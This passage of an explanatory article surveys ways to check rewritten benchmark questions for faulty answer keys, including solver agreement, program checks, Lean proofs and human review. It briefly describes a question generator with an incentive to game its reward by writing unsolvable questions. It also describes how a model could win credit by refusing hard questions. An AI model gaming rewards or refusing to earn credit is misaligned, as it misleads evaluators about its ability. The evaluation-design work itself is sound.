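It is realistic to expect wrong answer keys for about 10% of rewritten questions. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier rewriting methods and found wrong keys for 5% to 20% of the rewrites. Questions written by people can have even higher error rates. The same paper cites a review of Humanity's Last Exam that found only 59.6% of the exam's mathematics answers valid.

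### Why selecting for failure collects faulty questions

Keeping only the rewrites that models fail sharply raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 10 of 100 rewrites have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 90% of the sound ones. It fails 9 sound rewrites and all 10 faulty ones, so more than half of the questions it fails are faulty. If the model solves 98% of the sound rewrites, faulty questions make up about 85% of its failures. An evaluator therefore needs stricter checks when testing a frontier model than when testing a weak one.

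Each kind of rewrite tends to produce its own faults, as these versions of the chair question show:

| Kind of rewrite | Faulty change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The new text leaves out "5 days a week" | Lost information: the answer is $7,200 for a five-day week and $10,080 for a seven-day one |
| New numbers | "works 8 days a week" | Impossible value, though a program still returns $11,520 |
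| Distractors | "It gives every tenth chair to a school." | Outdated key: the answer is now $6,480, not $7,200 |
| Extra steps | "It spends half the money on wood and a third on wages. How much is left?" | Two readings: $1,200 if wages take a third of the total, $2,400 if they take a third of what remains |
| Changed conditions | "It never makes more than 50 chairs a week." | Contradiction: 12 chairs a day for 5 days is 60 |
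| Changed target | "At what whole-dollar price would it take in more than $7,200?" | Several correct answers: any price from $41 up |

### Model judges and agreement between solvers

The easiest check is to ask a model whether the rewritten question is clear and solvable and whether the answer key follows from it. The model catches obvious gaps, but it can approve a question that reads smoothly and has no definite answer, as the reviewer in AgenticMath did with the question about the truck and its cubic blocks. Asking the same model several times only helps with random mistakes. In a small test of HARDEN's three-vote check, all three votes agreed every time the check was wrong.

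A stronger check is to have several solvers answer the rewritten question without seeing the answer key. If the chair question doesn't say how many days a week the workshop operates, some solvers may assume five and others seven, and their different answers would show that the question is missing information.

However, solvers can also agree on a wrong answer. In the version of the chair question with limited demand, solvers who all multiply as before will agree on $7,200, although the answer is $7,000. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains small models to answer questions about videos, compared the majority answer in 7,420 sets of eight attempts with answers computed by a program. The majority was wrong in 52.5% of the sets, and in 14.8% all eight attempts chose the same wrong option. Strong solvers would do better, since even after training, the larger of the two models got only 42.8% of a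 separate set of questions right. But strong solvers will also often be wrong on the hard questions an evaluator is looking for.

Filtering by agreement also discards most of the hardest sound questions, because solvers can confirm only answers they can find. If the evaluator keeps a rewrite when at least five of eight attempts match the key, the test will retain 99.5% of the sound questions that solvers get right 90% of the time, but only 6% of those they get right 30% of the time. The checked test will therefore be easier than the unchecked one even if the generator made no mistakes.

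*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this loss. Over three rounds of generating integration problems, 4.6%, 7.0% and 8.7% of the candidates were sound problems that the solver failed in all ten attempts. A system that uses the solvers' most common answer as the key would either discard these problems or give them a wrong key. HARDEN's rule against versions that a model never solves loses sound problems in a similar way. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to examine a question more closely, but not to discard it.

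### Running a program

If a program computes the answer, nobody has to rely on solvers to find it. Zhou and colleagues examined the failures of VarBench, which turns each seed question into a template with a solution program. Some programs crashed, which is easy to detect. Others ran normally and returned a wrong answer. Another failure was a question that began "A week has 8 days" and asked for the number of hours in a week. A program can multiply 8 by 24 without an error, so only a check on the question's meaning or a condition on the template's values would catch this.

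*BenchEvolver* checks its programming problems by comparing three sources of answers to the public examples:

- the reference solution, from which the generator wrote the problem;
- a brute-force solver, a slow but simple program that a model writes from the problem statement alone;
- a model that reads only the statement and predicts the outputs.

Suppose the statement of the limited-demand problem said that the workshop stores unsold chairs but left out the limit of 5. The reference solution would still give $7,000, while the brute-force solver and the third witness would both carry 10 chairs into the second week and get $7,200. When the two answers based only on the statement match each other but not the reference, the error is probably in the statement or the reference. If only the brute-force solver disagrees, it probably has a bug.

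The system repairs whatever seems to be wrong and rejects the problem if three repairs, of any kind, don't resolve the disagreement. It then runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests. A timeout on a large test doesn't count against the problem.

That leaves the largest tests without an independent check, even though large inputs often make the problem hard. The comparison can also miss an ambiguity if all three sources resolve it the same way, which is more likely when one model supplies all of them.

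Scientific programming tasks rarely have a simple brute-force method, so *BenchEvolver* has a model write up to three solutions from the problem statement, and the best one must pass at least half of the tests. The researchers use this check to find gaps in the statement, not to prove that the science is right, because the model may make the same mistakes as the reference solution. In a later review, 89% to 98% of the accepted scientific problems were valid, depending on the generator.

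### Formal proof

RePro, published in September 2026, uses the strongest check. It keeps a rewritten mathematics problem only if it has a proof of the answer in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It works like this:

1. Qwen3-MAX rewrites the problem with new numbers, a new story or altered constraints, but doesn't solve it. The prompt tells it to keep the difficulty about the same.
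2. The same model screens the rewrite and rejects it if it is ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
3. A smaller model translates the rewrite into Lean. Qwen3-MAX compares the translation with the wording three times, and all three comparisons must find them consistent.
4. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, gets up to three attempts, and Lean checks each proof.
5. A model copies the answer from the proof, and a further check confirms that it is what the question asks for. The model can't do any arithmetic at this stage. If the proof contains "2 + 3", it can't report 5.

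One rewritten question describes two square plots of land, each 1,873 metres on a side. The sides of one grow by *y* metres and the sides of the other shrink by the same amount. The solver must find the smallest *y* at which their areas differ by at least the area of an original plot. The difference is 4 × 1,873 × *y*, so the answer is 1,873/4. The Lean proof shows that this value works and that no smaller positive value does, whereas substituting the answer into the problem would show only that it works.

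Zhou and colleagues compared RePro with three earlier methods. Auto-Dataset writes similar questions, ITD rewords questions while keeping the relations between their numbers, and VarBench uses templates. The last two columns give the share of seed questions for which each method produced a rewrite.

| Method | Correct keys, GSM8K | Correct keys, MATH | Seeds rewritten, GSM8K | Seeds rewritten, MATH |
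|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 59.2% |

Most faults in the earlier methods' rewrites were wrong answers rather than badly posed questions. On MATH, at least 96% of these rewrites were clear and complete, and at least 93% had a feasible solution.

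Errors also became more common as the problems got harder. For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answer keys fell from around 90% on the two easiest levels of MATH to between 75% and 80% on the two hardest. A model that solves 90% of problems with correct keys would therefore score about 81% on the easy levels and 67% to 72% on the hard ones, even if both were equally difficult for it.

RePro scores 100% partly by definition, since it keeps only the rewrites that pass and the researchers count an answer as correct if it has a verified proof. A human audit is better evidence. The auditors checked 600 rewrites from each method without seeing the proofs or the automatic verdicts, and found no faults in RePro's, so its true fault rate is probably below 0.5%. They also agreed with the automatic verdict on all 2,400 rewrites from the other methods, which is surprising because people can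 easily disagree about whether a question is ambiguous.

Some of RePro's advantage comes from the choice of seeds, because it drops problems that it can't prove. On the MATH seeds where RePro succeeded, 87% to 89% of the earlier methods' rewrites had correct answer keys, which narrows RePro's lead over Auto-Dataset from 20 points to 13.

Formal proof, like agreement between solvers, discards hard questions. RePro kept 92.2% of the problems it tried at the easiest level of MATH but only 33.7% at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from AIME 2025. A rejected problem may still be sound. When the researchers tried DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B instead, over 94% of the failed proofs contained stray formatting tokens that broke the Lean code. Both provers are small, and a stronger one would presumably keep many more of the hard problems.

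The proof also shows only that the Lean statement is true, not that it matches the English question. For the chair question, Lean would verify that 12 × 5 × 3 × 40 = 7,200. If the rewrite left out the number of working days and the translation assumed seven, Lean would also verify that 12 × 7 × 3 × 40 = 10,080. Only the model's screening can catch this mistake.

Even with correct answer keys, some models scored lower on the rewrites. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level, and Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on every level, by up to 15.1 points. Other models improved, often because the rewrite was clearer. For example, one seed question asks what value of *x* "will give the maximum value" of an expression, and a model may give the maximum instead of *x*. The rewrite asks for the *x* at which the expression "attains" its maximum. All the tested models have 14 billion parameters or fewer,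 so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Rewarding difficulty only after a validity check

A generator that learns from solvers' failures has an incentive to write broken questions, since nobody can solve them. Lai and colleagues, in work published in May 2026, removed the incentive by adding a verifier. Their generator writes a problem together with its solution, and a solver attempts the problem ten times. The reward is

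- 0 if the verifier rejects the problem or its solution;
- 1 minus the solver's accuracy if the verifier accepts them.

A sound problem that the solver gets right three times in ten earns 0.7, while an impossible one earns nothing.

One test used integration, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The generator can start with 2√*x* sin √*x* + 2 cos √*x* and differentiate it. The sine terms cancel, leaving cos √*x* for the solver to integrate. The algebra program SymPy then checks the solver's answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the question.

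The generator learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. At the start of training, 30.6% of its problems had a valid solution, and the solver answered 36.2% of those correctly. After 50 steps, 65.2% were valid, but they were slightly easier, and the solver's accuracy on them rose to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% were valid and the solver's accuracy had fallen to 17.6%. The solver was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so a problem didn't have to be very difficult to count as hard.

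For general mathematics, the researchers replaced SymPy with a model judge, DeepSeek V3.2, and they warn that it can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems. It also doesn't check whether a change makes sense as a way to add difficulty. One of their showcase problems gives two facts about the angles of a triangle with sides *a*, *b* and *c* and asks for

tan((*A* − *B*)/2) × tan(*C*/2)

The rewrite adds the condition *a*/13 = *b*/15. By the law of tangents, the requested product equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so this condition alone gives −1/14 and the other two are unnecessary. The problem is valid, and the small solver failed every attempt at it, but anyone who knows the law of tangents will find it easier than the seed problem.

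### When people and an automatic check disagree

Human reviewers are the usual last resort, but they can be unreliable too. Kumaran and colleagues recruited people with jobs in finance or healthcare and showed them 40 rewrites from HARDEN's search, 20 from FinQA and 20 from PubMedQA. HARDEN's automatic check had accepted half and rejected the rest. Three participants judged whether each rewrite still supported the original answer, with the changes highlighted. The majority accepted 39 of the 40, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

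One explanation is that the check is too strict and rejects sound rewrites, which would waste effort but wouldn't make questions seem harder than they are. Another is that the participants missed the errors. They knew that the original answer was correct and had just explained why, which may have inclined them to accept it again. Kumaran and colleagues say that the interface may have made errors hard to spot and needs a redesign.

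A separate task gives some reason to doubt the finance participants' judgment. When asked whether cases looked realistic, they accepted 60% of the genuine FinQA cases and 60% of those written by GPT-3.5, an old and weak model. The automatic check accepted 90% of the genuine cases and none of GPT-3.5's. The healthcare participants distinguished the two better, accepting 95% of genuine cases and 60% of GPT-3.5's, while the check accepted 100% and 90%. The check therefore did better than the participants in finance but worse in healthcare.

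The participants approved almost everything, so their approval is weak evidence that either the accepted or the rejected rewrites are sound. A review like this needs to include some rewrites with known errors, to test whether the reviewers can find them.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a second, similar study with 25 altered FinQA questions that two of the co-authors labelled themselves. The check matched their verdict on 18 of the 21 questions where they agreed (95% interval 65% to 95%). It caught all 10 errors that a model introduced on purpose, but only 5 of the 7 that people made by hand. The two it missed were a mismatched location and a shifted time period. It also wrongly rejected a question with a changed table header, although the surrounding text made the meaning clear.

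A miss rate of 2 errors in 17 matters more in a search than for a single question, because a search gives errors many chances to get through. If 11 of the 44 versions that HARDEN writes for a question were invalid and the check missed each with that probability, at least one would pass about 75% of the time. The search would then favour the invalid version, because models tend to fail such questions. The second study also left out PubMedQA, where one model's score had fallen to roughly chance, so it is still unclear how much of that drop was false difficulty.

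### Questions with no answer

An unsolvable question can still be a valid test if the evaluator makes it unsolvable on purpose and marks models on whether they notice. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) alters sound questions to build its Missing-Premise Benchmark of 274 problems with missing or conflicting information. Several models did better when a number was missing than when the alteration weakened a condition or a qualifier. In the chair question, deleting the $40 leaves an obvious gap. Changing "sells each chair for $40" to "sells most chairs for $40" is easier to overlook, because every number needed for the old calculation is still there.

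Rejected questions can supply such tests. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level problems written by mathematicians, reuses submissions that failed its quality checks because of contradictions or missing assumptions. A model has to say that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a brief explanation. A confident answer counts as wrong, and so does a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics. If such refusals counted as correct, a model could get credit for declining a question that looks difficult.

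Marking is harder when a model changes its answer or hedges. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) marks the model's final position. If a model notes that the number of working days is missing, then assumes five and answers $7,200, it is marked as having treated the question as solvable. This rule is simple but can be unfair to a helpful response. For example, "It takes in $1,440 for each day it works per week, so $7,200 for a five-day week" identifies the gap and gives everything that follows from the facts. An evaluator should decide in advance whether such a conditional answer counts, and tell the models.

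The test also needs solvable questions, preferably the sound originals, because otherwise a model that calls every question unsolvable would get full marks. Reporting the scores on solvable and unsolvable questions separately shows whether a model that spots more faulty questions has also begun to reject good ones.
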